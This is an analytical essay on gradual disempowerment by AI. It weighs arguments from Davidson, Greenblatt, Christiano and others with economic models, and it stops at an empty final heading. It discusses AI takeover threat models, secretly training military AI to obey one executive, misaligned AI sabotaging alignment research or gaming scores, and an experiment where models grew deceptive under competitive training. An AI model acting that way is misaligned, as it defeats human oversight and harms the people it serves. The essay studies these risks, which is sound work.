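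Davidson found his own story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Cultures often change radically because an older generation dies off, and he does not expect that to happen in this future. He thinks AI systems that have to be truthful where people can check them may well be truthful elsewhere too. Employees of AI companies would also have strong reasons to want honest systems, which the companies could use internally even if they did not sell them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This guess comes from what he calls rough notes, which do not measure how fast such beliefs could spread.

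### Who gains from the silence?

Kuran's theory explains how an arrangement can last even when most people dislike it. In his cases the beneficiaries are human, such as the Shah or the white Americans who gained from segregation.

Suppose the founder in the boardroom example can switch off the AI system and decide what happens to the profits. The seven silent directors are then helping the founder, and the result is power concentration. If nobody can switch the system off, humans have lost control of the company. The directors' silence explains why they did not prevent this, but not why the system kept running for purposes of its own, or why the founder, who had the most to lose, gave up the ability to switch it off.

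## If rulers no longer need soldiers or taxpayers, who holds power?

A ruler whom most people openly oppose can still try to stay in power by force, but so far this has required many people's help. If a president orders the army to clear a square full of protesters, officers have to pass on the order and soldiers have to carry it out. Any of them may refuse, especially if they have relatives in the crowd. The workers who produce the army's food and fuel may go on strike. Soldiers' wages come largely from taxes, which people can pay only if they earn something.

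An invented example shows how much this can restrain a ruler. Suppose his income is 100 units a year, and protesters demand a reform that would cost him 30. Crushing the protest would cost 10 in bonuses for the troops and 15 in output lost to strikes. He also faces a one-in-five chance that the troops refuse and he loses all 100, an average loss of 20. Repression would therefore cost him a total of 45, so he does better to grant the reform. The table shows how these figures change as machines replace troops and workers.

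| What machines do | Paying for force | Strikes | Risk of refusal | Total cost of repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fighting nor production | 10 | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| Fighting and policing | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| Fighting, policing and nearly all production | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The last column also shows the most the ruler would give up to avoid a fight. Once machines do the policing, he refuses the reform he would have granted before. Once they also do the work, the protesters can get almost nothing from him.

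The order in which machines replace workers and soldiers also matters. If they replaced workers first, soldiers would have more leverage than anyone else and might use it to take power for themselves. If they replaced soldiers first, workers could still strike. The machines would also need engineers to maintain them, and engineers can refuse orders, but a ruler can pay, watch and replace a few hundred engineers far more easily than 100,000 soldiers. Designers could build military AI that rejects unlawful orders. This would restore some of the restraint that came from soldiers being able to refuse, as long as the ruler could not alter the system.

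### The vote as a concession

Between 1832 and 1884, a British Parliament controlled by a wealthy elite gave the vote to growing numbers of poorer men. The elite had reason to expect these men would want to tax the rich, and taxes did rise, from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite extended the vote mainly because it feared revolution.

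The elite could have promised money instead, but it could then have stopped paying once the danger had passed. The vote is harder to take back, and it lets poor people keep taxing the rich in years without unrest.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor are a majority and can always overthrow the elite, but a revolution destroys some or all of the country's capital. In quiet years it would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one. Each year has probability *q* of being dangerous, perhaps because of a recession or a lost war, and enough capital would then survive to make a revolution worthwhile.

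Suppose 80 poor people have incomes of 10 each and 20 rich people have incomes of 160 each, for a total of 4,000. The government can tax at most 40 per cent, because at higher rates people would move their work out of the taxed economy. If it taxes at that rate and divides the revenue equally among everyone, each poor person has 22 and each rich person has 112. A revolution in a dangerous year would leave 40 per cent of total income, or 1,600, for the poor to share, which gives each of them 20 a year from then on.

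If the poor have the vote, they get 22 every year and have no reason to revolt. If they don't, the elite pays them only in dangerous years, and their average income is

22*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 12*q*.

When half of all years are dangerous, the average is 16, and poor people who care about the long run will revolt unless they get the vote. When nine years in ten are dangerous, the average is 20.8, and handouts are enough to keep the peace. A frequent threat of revolt can therefore make democracy less likely, because it makes promises of future handouts believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy. Full democracy came in 1919, after the German armies had collapsed.

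If there are no dangerous years, *q* is zero. The elite then neither shares its income nor extends the vote, and poor people's incomes stay at 10. AI could leave them worse off than the model implies, because part of that 10 is a return on their skills, which AI could make less valuable. Inequality would also make revolution more tempting, but the model assumes that every attempted revolution succeeds, which would probably not be true against an automated army.

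Most people in rich countries can already vote, and the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson drop that assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions*. Democracy redistributes income, which gives the rich a reason to back a coup, and a stronger one in more unequal societies. In the example, each rich person would gain 48 a year by ending democracy. Automation could increase that gain and also make a coup easier.

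The British record fits the account fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots had been breaking out for two decades. In the calmer 1850s, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but the House of Commons was largely hostile because it saw no need. Parliament extended the vote in 1867, after an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park.

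But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between elite factions and pressure from the middle class probably also contributed, especially to votes for women. Those influences might protect the vote even if nobody feared a revolution. Democracy also leads to redistribution less reliably than the model suggests. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that it does not uniformly reduce inequality after taxes. The history supports the claim that fear of revolt helped people win the vote, but it can't show whether they would lose it without that fear.

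### What oil states can show

Some governments already depend less than others on what their people produce. A state that sells oil abroad can fund itself with the proceeds, and it needs relatively few workers to pump the oil. Political scientists call it a rentier state because it relies on rents, or income from owning something scarce. If governments treat people well only because they need them, rentier states should be less democratic than others.

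Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its oil reliance as fuel exports divided by the size of the economy five years earlier. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the state's earlier score. He estimated that a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

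The harm was greater in poor countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that finds a field producing 10 billion dollars' worth of oil a year. He calculated that the country would lose 0.93 points over five years if its average income were 800 dollars, even after allowing for the benefits of becoming richer, but only 0.16 points if its average income were 8,000 dollars.

Minerals had much the same effect as oil, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. Farming employs many people, and its earnings go mostly to private owners. The harm therefore seems to come from money that reaches the state without first being earned by many people, as income from state-owned AI might.

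Ross then examined how oil affected democracy. States that relied more on taxes such as those on income, profits and sales tended to become more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, although they did not have more soldiers for their size. Accounting for military spending reduced the effect by 6 per cent. Taxes and military spending leave most of the effect unexplained, though his measures were crude.

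A more serious problem is that comparing countries with each other can link oil to autocracy even where oil did not cause it. If an old monarchy finds oil and a neighbouring republic does not, oil and autocracy will appear together even if the monarchy was no more democratic before the discovery. A better test compares each country with itself over time. When Ross tried this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, as he reported in a footnote.

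Haber and Menaldo made this kind of comparison their main test in *A Reappraisal of the Resource Curse* (2008; final version published in 2011). They objected that earlier researchers had started observing countries long after oil or mineral exports began, when little was left to change. Using longer historical records, they found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy or made transitions to it less complete. They also found that the earlier results were fragile under standard statistical checks.

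Haber and Menaldo's method suits the question better because the claim is about what happens to a country when its government stops needing taxpayers. Their result should lower confidence that losing this need is enough to make a government less democratic. But an average effect near zero is still compatible with harm in some countries and not in others.

Oil is also an incomplete test of what AI might do, because no oil state has been able to do without workers and soldiers at the same time. Iran's government spent much of its oil money on the military before 1979, but the Shah still needed people to serve as soldiers, and he fell when the people he relied on stopped supporting him. Norway is more reassuring, because it found oil and stayed democratic. But its fuel exports in 1995 were only about 13 per cent of its economy, and its government still needed people to work and pay taxes.

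### From oil to AI

Facial recognition shows more directly how AI can help a government control people. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and co-authors, studied how local governments in China used the technology. It found that officials bought more of it after local unrest, and that these purchases then reduced unrest. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more new products, so the demand for control helped the industry grow.

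Facial recognition can let a smaller police force do more by helping it find organisers before a crowd forms, though officers still have to make the arrests. In the earlier example, this would make repression easier even while all the officers were human. The Chinese case therefore supports the claim that AI strengthens rulers against protesters, but it does not show officials losing control to AI systems.

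In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison with oil to the whole economy. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments and companies to invest less in people once AI does the work. Nobody would have to plan this. A finance minister might cut university budgets simply to save money on training that employers no longer wanted.

One objection is that democracies already support many people who produce nothing for sale. Pensioners receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote. If elections still decided who governs, people without jobs could also vote for their own support. The intelligence curse is most dangerous where leaders can ignore an election result, or where they can rig an election without fearing strikes or a mutiny. This leaves open whether a state that supported its citizens could keep up with one that didn't.

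A small group might also use AI to take power deliberately. A coup leader normally has to persuade or deceive enough officers to keep their units from fighting back. If AI systems ran most of the army, he might need to control only those systems. A minister could gain control by changing who is authorized to give them orders, and an executive at the company that built them could do so by secretly training them to obey him. Either could then act before the public or most of the government knew what was happening.

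In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson treats the intelligence curse and coups as different routes to concentrated power. In the intelligence curse, elites let markets and competition run their course, and everyone else loses influence along the way. In a coup, someone seizes power illegitimately. Davidson finds coups more worrying because they would leave power in fewer hands and because resistance might come too late. He argues that a gradual loss gives people time to understand the problem as it develops, and that AI could help them respond.

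But people can respond only if they still have some power. In the example at the start of this section, protesters could win a reform worth 30 units when repression cost 45, but not once it cost 20. If they waited until the harm was obvious, they might understand it better but be less able to stop it. Davidson's advice to leave the problem for later is safer for people who would keep power than for those who would lose it.

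### Who would rule?

Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence, but he thinks it would pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, business executives and government officials. In his view, the people with formal authority over the state would keep that authority unless the AI systems were misaligned. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would all lose power. He argues that they would want truthful AI advisers, who would warn them of the danger.

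Fabien Roger, the sceptic who set out three conditions for human control in the forum discussion, reached a similar view. He expected the dynamics Kulveit and his co-authors describe to lead to concentrated human power or a takeover by plainly misaligned AI. He could imagine a state spending heavily on huge AI projects, but thought it much less likely that no shareholder, taxpayer or corrupt politician would get rich from them. He asked for a simple story in which every step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems whose values no human endorsed. He said his own position was far from airtight.

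One of the paper's co-authors answered that politicians already fail to change systems that harm their citizens, partly because of their own incentives, and that the mechanisms that keep countries friendly to their citizens are fragile. Both points are reasons to fear for citizens, but they give less reason to fear for politicians, who may tolerate a harmful system because they benefit from it.

Forecasts can fail to separate a few people seizing power from humans as a whole losing control. One commenter who took the paper's side put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, at about 40 per cent. Someone who thought a dictatorship likely and total human disempowerment almost impossible could give the same number, so it is little help in judging the risk of total disempowerment.

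The evidence here supports power concentrating in a few people much more strongly than it supports power moving to AI systems. The British elite shared power with other people when it felt threatened, and the oil states that stayed undemocratic had human rulers. In China, officials used facial recognition against citizens. An automated army that obeys one general is also under human control, even if everyone else fares badly.

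### Would anyone notice the next loss?

Defenders of the paper can reply that concentrating power makes it more likely that the elite will later lose control. In an army of 100,000 soldiers, many people can notice strange orders, and some can refuse them. Courts, journalists and rival parties may also expose a system that has stopped doing what its owners want. A ruler who replaces the soldiers with machines and silences the critics removes these checks on the machines as well as on himself.

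Suppose an AI system that runs part of the army has a hidden fault, and each person who oversees it has a 5 per cent chance of noticing. If 100 people oversee it independently, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰,

or about 99 per cent. If only ten do, the chance is about 40 per cent. It is lower still if they are afraid to tell the ruler that his system is failing, as people around a dictator often are.

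Having fewer people in charge removes some protection against error, but this loss could be overstated. A hundred overseers who all rely on the same AI reports may miss the same fault, while ten experts with good tools may find it. A ruler also has an unusually strong reason to test whether his army obeys him, and the means to do it. Davidson adds that a small group should find it easier than a large one to agree on precautions. That may make it easier to act on an error once someone finds it.

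The larger gap in the argument is that fewer checks make a failure harder to catch but do not cause one. The elite would lose power as well only if its AI systems pursued aims of their own or its institutions became impossible for anyone to steer. The co-author who answered Roger said that one reason for studying gradual disempowerment was that it could make an AI takeover more likely, but conceded that the paper had not developed this connection very far. It is reasonable to argue that a narrow elite would be more exposed to such a failure, but the claim that it would then lose control is so far mostly an assertion. Defending that claim would require a separate account of how rulers lose control of their own AI systems.

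## Does a group that keeps humans in charge lose to one that does not?

Owners, rulers and executives have strong selfish reasons to keep control of their AI systems. The defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* who called the world highly dysfunctional thought competition could still cause them to lose that control. He explained why by imagining two teams, each made up of people and AI systems.

Humans run both teams at the start, and every week each team decides whether its humans should stay in charge for another week. Team A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's humans ask for the same, on the condition that they are sure to stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives the week. The defender predicted that team A would survive and that its humans would no longer be in power.

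Part of the prediction follows from logic alone. The condition can never make B stronger, because A's AI can use any plan that B's AI can, plus all the plans that break B's condition. But the model doesn't specify how much weaker the condition makes B. If A finishes the week with 100 units of power and B with 99.9, B has given up only a thousandth of its strength, yet it loses everything because the rules let only one team survive.

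The defender expected a much bigger gap. He argued that once AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for its people to reach a thoughtful decision will not last. Greenblatt replied that if B's AI is capable and reliably does what B's people want, they can let it make every decision as fast as A's AI does and still keep control, as long as they choose what to do with the proceeds.

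### Greenblatt's version of the race

Greenblatt thought two teams were a reasonable model but wanted to change some of its assumptions. He asked why both teams couldn't survive, and whether B would fall behind once or keep falling behind. He also changed B's goal to giving its people as much power as possible on average, so that it could take risks that are worth taking. A team that must be certain of staying in charge has to reject any plan with the slightest risk, however good the plan is otherwise.

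Greenblatt's teams are two AI companies at the start of a period of very rapid AI progress, and governments do nothing. Company A only wants AI systems descended from its own to have power. Company B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. B may start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. Greenblatt kept the winner-takes-everything rule to show that his argument did not depend on dropping it.

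If researchers have solved alignment, B's AI can pursue power in exactly the same way as A's. It spends a tiny fraction of its resources on keeping B's people alive and lets them decide how the resources are ultimately used. B then wins almost half the time.

If they have not, B has to stop and work on the problem. Greenblatt supposed that one month of extra work would give B an even chance of success. Success here includes reaching AI systems that are not yet fully aligned but are trying to keep humans in power and to align themselves better. To win, B must start more than a month ahead, which is true in two of the six months in the range, and the work must succeed. The chance of both is

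2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The delay cuts B's chance from a half to a third, and the risk that the work fails cuts it further, to a sixth. Working for longer might not help. Suppose each month of work halves the remaining chance of failure. After two months, B has a three-quarters chance of an aligned system, but it is still ahead only if it began with a lead of more than two months, so its overall chance drops to an eighth.

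Greenblatt did not present the one-in-six figure as good news, but he argued that these losses were a different problem from gradual disempowerment, since humans lose because B failed to align its AI in time and A's people never cared about staying in control. If A's people did care, the two companies could in principle agree to slow down. But a company that cared about human control could still behave like A if it wrongly believed its system was already safe enough.

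How often the teams race also matters. Greenblatt's companies race once, while the defender's teams race every week. If staying in charge gave B even a 1 per cent chance of elimination each week, B would have a 59 per cent chance of lasting a year and about half of one per cent of lasting ten.

### Paying once or paying every year

When several groups can survive side by side, the result depends on how fast each of them grows. Suppose that everything outside human control grows at a rate *g* a year, while human resources grow more slowly, at *g* − *d*. The gap *d* is a continuing alignment tax. If humans start with *H* and everything else adds up to *N*, then after *t* years the ratio between them is

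*H*e^((*g* − *d*)*t*) / *N*e^(*gt*) = (*H*/*N*) × e^(−*dt*).

The growth rate *g* cancels out of the ratio of human resources to all others. If *h* is the human share, this ratio is *h*/(1 − *h*), and it shrinks in proportion to e^(−*dt*). The table shows what happens to a human share that starts at 90 per cent, a ratio of nine to one.

| Yearly gap in growth (*d*) | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
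|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| 1% | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| 5% | 85% | 42% | 6% |
| 20% | 55% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If humans instead lose half of their resources once, they have 45 units left against the other side's 10, and their share drops from 90 to 82 per cent. It then stays there as long as both sides grow equally fast. A growth gap of 5 per cent a year does more damage than this within about 15 years, even though losing half at once looks far worse.

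People might not notice a yearly gap in growth. If human resources grow at 5 per cent a year and everything else grows at 10 per cent, humans are 148 times richer after a century, but their share of all resources is 6 per cent.

The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of a delay. If rivals double their resources every month, a group that stops for one month ends up with half as much relative to them, which is the 82 per cent case. If rivals double every year, a one-month stop leaves the group only about 6 per cent behind, and the human share falls from 90 to 89.5 per cent. The one-month delay in Greenblatt's race mattered so much mainly because the loser got nothing.

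Small differences in growth rate matter more when growth is very fast. Suppose rivals double their resources every ten months and humans double theirs every eleven. The ratio of human to rival resources then halves every 110 months, and the human share falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent in about 29 years.

Slower growth, like waste, can lower the human share only once something is outside human control, such as a company like A that has handed itself over. The formula also applies only if each side keeps what it has. A side that had fallen to 6 per cent might not be able to stop the other from taking its remaining share by force, so the last part of the decline could be sudden.

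### Copying a rival's strategy

The main reason to expect *d* to be small is that humans with aligned AI could copy whatever an unaligned AI did to gain influence, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to use it for. Copying is plausible because a power station or a data centre is equally useful whatever its owner eventually wants.

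The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the player who goes second had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could put a cross anywhere and then follow that strategy as if going second. An extra cross never hurts, so the first player would also be certain to win. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

The proof does not show which squares the first player should choose. In the board game Hex, a similar argument proves that the first player can always win, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. Human groups could face the same difficulty if a good strategy exists but their AI cannot find it, or if the humans cannot tell that it is good.

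The cryptographer Wei Dai raised this objection in the comments on Christiano's post. People make mistakes about their own goals, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans without them. People may also fail to understand a complicated strategy that an unaligned AI uses, and so be unable to copy it. Christiano answered that he had in mind a request to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than a narrow order such as to start a car company. With help from other AI systems, people might also be able to check a plan they could not have devised themselves. That would answer much of Dai's objection, but the checking would take time and money.

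Another exception is that people want things besides future influence. Christiano imagined a world in which an unaligned AI has 1 per cent of the resources and humans have 99 per cent. The AI spends all of its resources on future influence, but humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI then competes with 1 unit against 9.9, and ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. He considered this a one-time loss, which a human majority might recover by taxing savers.

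Whether the human share of resources falls only once or keeps falling depends on who does the spending. Suppose humans start with 99 units of wealth and the AI with 1. If a tenth of human wealth belongs to people who save as much as the AI does, their 9.9 units will always grow as fast as its 1 unit. But if every human, rich or poor, spends nine-tenths of their income each year and wealth earns 5 per cent, human wealth grows at 0.5 per cent a year while the AI's grows at 5 per cent. Humans then fall from 99 per cent of resources to half in about a century.

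People may also choose not to copy a good strategy. Christiano worried that some would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Replying to Davidson, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author described a more calculated choice, in which someone accepts a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over and does as it pleases. Each such deal would put pressure on others to accept one, because even people who think further ahead need enough power to survive in the meantime. Davidson thought this story relied on misalignment, since the person could otherwise hand over to an AI that represented them. The co-author disagreed, saying that people might face a trade-off between power now and power later and choose badly.

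A group that keeps humans in charge is also vulnerable because it has to keep them alive. An unaligned AI might not mind a poisoned atmosphere or an epidemic, so it can make threats that humans cannot safely copy. Greenblatt thought it quite plausible that conflict during a period of very rapid AI progress would kill more than half of all people. But he did not expect biological weapons to kill everyone unless a misaligned AI was also trying to take over, and he was optimistic that people could protect themselves against such weapons within a year or two of having AI systems far more capable than humans. On that view, the surviving humans would suffer an enormous one-time loss but could still compete.

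### What it costs to keep people alive

Company B also has to feed its people. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone in the world costs about 1 per cent of global GDP. That share would shrink if AI made the economy much bigger. He also thought that turning existing food into energy for AI would be harder than getting the energy in other ways.

A fixed cost matters less as an economy grows. Suppose humans own 90 of 100 units of wealth, all earning 10 per cent a year, and spend 1 per cent of their first year's income, or 0.09 units, on food. If the food bill never rises, paying it every year for ever has the same effect on their later wealth as giving up 0.9 units at the start. Their share of total wealth settles only about a tenth of a percentage point below 90 per cent.

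Another participant in the discussion objected that food was too low a standard, and that letting people live as comfortably as they do today would cost closer to 100 per cent of today's GDP. People who spent all their income would have nothing left to invest, so their wealth would not grow while their rivals' wealth did. Greenblatt answered that he had only claimed that it is cheap to keep people physically alive.

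The result depends heavily on whether people's standards rise. Suppose humans start by spending half of their 9 units of income, while everyone else reinvests everything. If humans keep spending 4.5 units a year, the effect is the same as losing half of their resources once, and their share settles at 82 per cent. If they instead spend half of their income every year, the first year looks the same, but their resources grow at 5 per cent a year while the rest grow at 10. Their share then falls to 42 per cent after 50 years and 6 per cent after 100.

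The number of people also matters. One commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagined that unlimited reproduction could overwhelm any welfare system, for instance if people created frozen embryos and legally attached AI minds to them to claim benefits. Davidson thought it would be very cheap to support everyone now alive and allow each person up to eight children, though stricter limits would be needed in the longer run.

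The participant who objected about living standards also compared two companies with 10,000 dollars a month to spend. The first employs a person for 5,000 dollars and spends the rest on five automated workers. The second buys ten automated workers. If every worker produces the same amount, each unit of output costs the first company two-thirds more. Investors will back the second company, which can cut prices until the first goes bankrupt.

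Like the hammer factory example, this is a good argument that people will lose their jobs, which Greenblatt did not dispute. But the investors are still people, and they keep control as long as owners can still control what they own.

The same participant applied the argument to countries. A country that pays all its citizens an income could lose to one that spends the money on power. Here the cost could be large, because a state that gives away a third of its income has a third less to invest. The cost would be smaller if the payments stayed fixed while the economy grew. Even if the country that neglects its citizens wins, its rulers are still in charge unless they have lost control of their AI systems.

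Humans also need a habitable planet. Greenblatt mentioned an extreme case in which industry grows so fast that its waste heat boils the oceans. He thought rivals would probably prevent this, and guessed that ignoring the damage would speed up their growth by much less than a year in total, partly because industry could move into space. Protecting the Earth would then mean a one-time delay for humans.

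### The cost of checking

The defender expected checking AI systems to remain a burden even if researchers solved alignment. He gave the example of an aligned AI that offers to build its own successor and tells its users that the successor has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned but will let them beat their rivals. He thought many people would accept. If they accepted the same offer repeatedly, the chance that every successor was aligned would fall below half after seven generations and to about 10 per cent after 22. Humans can lose control in this example even though the AI is honest and does what its users want.

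A group that refuses the gamble has to check each new generation of AI systems. Suppose a new generation arrives every year, checking takes a month, and the group's resources stop growing during that month while its rivals' keep doubling every year. The group then falls behind by about 5.8 per cent a year, enough to reduce a 90 per cent share of resources to 50 per cent in 38 years. The true gap would be smaller, since the group could keep using its old system while it checked the new one. But the group would fall further behind with each check, even though each delay would look like a one-time setback.

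Greenblatt thought a group would bear the main burden once. After the first hard month, it would have AI systems that wanted to stay aligned and could do the remaining work themselves. He acknowledged that these systems might fail to align their successors, but still counted this as a one-time loss. He thought it plausible that the systems' values could drift over time unless the group kept bearing a substantial burden to prevent it, though he would not call that gradual disempowerment.

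In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson gives a fuller argument for expecting the tax to disappear. A slow loss of control would take years, during which millions of AI systems could be working on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If they were reasonably well aligned to begin with, they would make some progress, and the better-aligned systems that resulted would make more. If they were too badly aligned for this, they might be deliberately sabotaging the work, which is the familiar danger of an AI takeover. They might also care only about getting a good score and not about solving the problem. But they would then have no reason to hide this once they had the score, so people would probably notice. Davidson therefore doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for long.

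He also gives reasons why they might. It could be very hard to work out what people would want if they thought carefully about it. The problem could also get harder as AI systems became more intelligent and their work more complicated, so that even millions of researchers would not keep up. A society losing interest in the truth might also spend a shrinking share of its economy on the research.

Davidson's conclusion can hold even if the tax shrinks gradually. If *d* started at 5 per cent and research halved it every ten years, a human share that began at 90 per cent would never fall below 81 per cent. If *d* stayed at 5 per cent, the share would be almost nothing after two centuries. So the case for gradual disempowerment depends on the research stalling or companies ignoring its results. The co-author who replied to Davidson expected companies to ignore them, because he thought safe systems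 would perform so much worse than unsafe ones that competition would stop people from using a solution they already had.

### An experiment on competing for approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou (2025) tested whether language models make more false or harmful statements after being trained to compete for an audience. They used two fairly small models, with about 8 billion parameters each, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning in elections and writing social media posts. The models wrote competing messages, and another language model, playing members of the audience, chose the ones it preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In one version, the models also learned to predict what the audience would think.

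They often did, even though their instructions told them to be truthful. The table shows the increases that El and Zou highlight.

| Task | Competitive gain | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

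These changes are relative to the models' starting rates, so disinformation nearly tripled in the social media task but may still be fairly rare. The audiences were also simulated. Real customers might return a product that did not match its description, and a company that lied too often might end up in court.

The experiment supports the claim that training AI to win people's approval can make it less honest without anyone intending this, but it is weak evidence that an honest group would lose. To test that, researchers would have to train one model only to win and another to win without lying, then compare their sales. Some of the 6.3 per cent gain may have come from clearer or livelier writing that an honest model could also have learned. Even if all of it came from deception, a seller who refused to lie would give up about 6 per cent of sales. That loss would lead to a continuing gap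 in growth only if the dishonest seller kept investing the extra profit in getting ahead.

No one in the experiment lost control of resources to an AI, either. In a real market, the extra money would go to the seller. The experiment is more relevant to whether people can rely on what AI systems tell them, because a company that trains its AI advisers to please customers might teach them to hide bad news. Davidson's story about flattering AI systems depends on something like this.

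### The very long run

Over a long enough period, even a tiny disadvantage could eliminate a group. Nick Bostrom worried in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition could eliminate the things that make life worth living. People may have evolved to enjoy music, humour and play partly because doing them well showed health and intelligence. If future minds found easier ways to prove their abilities, those that spent time on such things would lose ground to those that only worked. In another scenario, minds running on computers hand over one task after another to specialised programs, until nobody conscious is left. Bostrom thought that preventing this might require a singleton, a single authority at the highest level that could control how such minds evolve.

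In 2012 Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run future, argued that a group could keep its values and still compete if it was willing to delay acting on them. He imagined two civilisations spreading through space from neighbouring stars. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can spread just as aggressively until they reach the farthest galaxies they can, and only then use what they have claimed to create happy lives.

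In the meantime, they only have to carry an instruction to do so. A probe that can build copies of itself at another star already needs an enormous amount of information, such as star maps and engineering designs. Shulman estimated that the extra instructions might add a billionth to that information and slow the probe by only a trillionth, because the data is a small part of its weight. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter far less than ordinary accidents along the way.

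The universe is expanding, and most galaxies are moving away too fast for anyone to reach, which limits how far the Eudaimonians and Locusts can spread. Without that limit, a disadvantage of a trillionth would eventually decide the contest. In the share formula, the result depends on *d* multiplied by *t*, and here both are limited. Shulman also argued that the Eudaimonians would not gradually turn into Locusts. Animals change through errors in copying their genes, but computers can compare several copies of an instruction and correct the mistakes.

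The economist Robin Hanson, who had written about how a race to colonise space could burn up most of its resources, agreed that this could work but said it would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. Another commenter pointed out that the Eudaimonians might have to keep defending their stars against attackers, and that waiting would not remove this need. Shulman thought the distances between stars would make defence easier, and that a civilisation under threat could at least use its resources quickly.

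People on Earth would give up much less by waiting than Bostrom's scenarios suggest, because their AI systems could compete for them. As a worst case, Davidson imagines leaders waiting in a bunker, or storing scans of their brains, during ferocious economic and military competition. Later they come out and take control of whatever their AI delegates have gathered. This would require patience and delegates that stayed loyal, and other people and AI systems would still have to recognise the leaders' claim to the resources when they came out.

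## If machines do all the earning, who owns the proceeds?

The leaders in Davidson's bunker expect that when they come out, they will still own the fortune their AI systems built. If machines did all the work, most people would depend on a similar expectation, because they could live only on what they owned or what others gave them.

A person who loses a job to automation can still earn income as a shareholder. In the earlier example of two companies, the fully automated one undercuts the one that still pays a person 5,000 dollars a month, and that person loses the job. But the former employee could own shares in the winning company. At a return of 5 per cent a year, shares worth 1.2 million dollars would replace the salary. Few employees own nearly that much, so most would end up poorer. The human share of resources, however, depends on whether the shareholders are people, however few they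 are.

### Davidson's argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that human influence will fall because people will stop earning wages. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that income which no longer goes to workers will go to the owners of capital, such as buildings, chips and companies. If AI systems can't own anything, all those owners are human. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. After full automation it produces 1,000 units, and the owners get all of them. Humans receive all the income both before and after automation, although most of them may have lost their livelihoods.

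Davidson then supposes that AI systems can earn wages and keep them. He expects cheap copying to drive those wages down. Say an AI accountant costs one dollar an hour to run, including electricity and chip rental, and charges three. The two-dollar profit makes it worthwhile to run more copies, until the added supply pushes the price down to about one dollar. The AI accountant then has nothing left to save, and the dollar goes to whoever owns the chips and the power station. Davidson calls this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who thought population growth would keep wages near the minimum people need to survive.

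An AI system might keep earning high wages if it had a skill or reputation that others could not copy. An AI system that owned its chips would also collect the rent on them. Davidson suggests that governments could tax high AI wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. A tax on all AI income could do much to protect the human share of wealth. In the earlier example, human wealth grew at 5 per cent a year, because people spent half their income, while all other wealth grew at 10 per cent. If AI systems held that other wealth, a 50 per cent tax on their income would slow its growth to 5 per cent as well, and the human share would stop falling even if people spent all the revenue.

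Davidson also doubts that competition would lead anyone to give AI systems property. An owner who wants to beat a rival can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the money. People might grant AI systems property out of sympathy, but competition would not be the cause. He accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and that his argument implies a large concentration of economic power.

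### Keeping up with a changing economy

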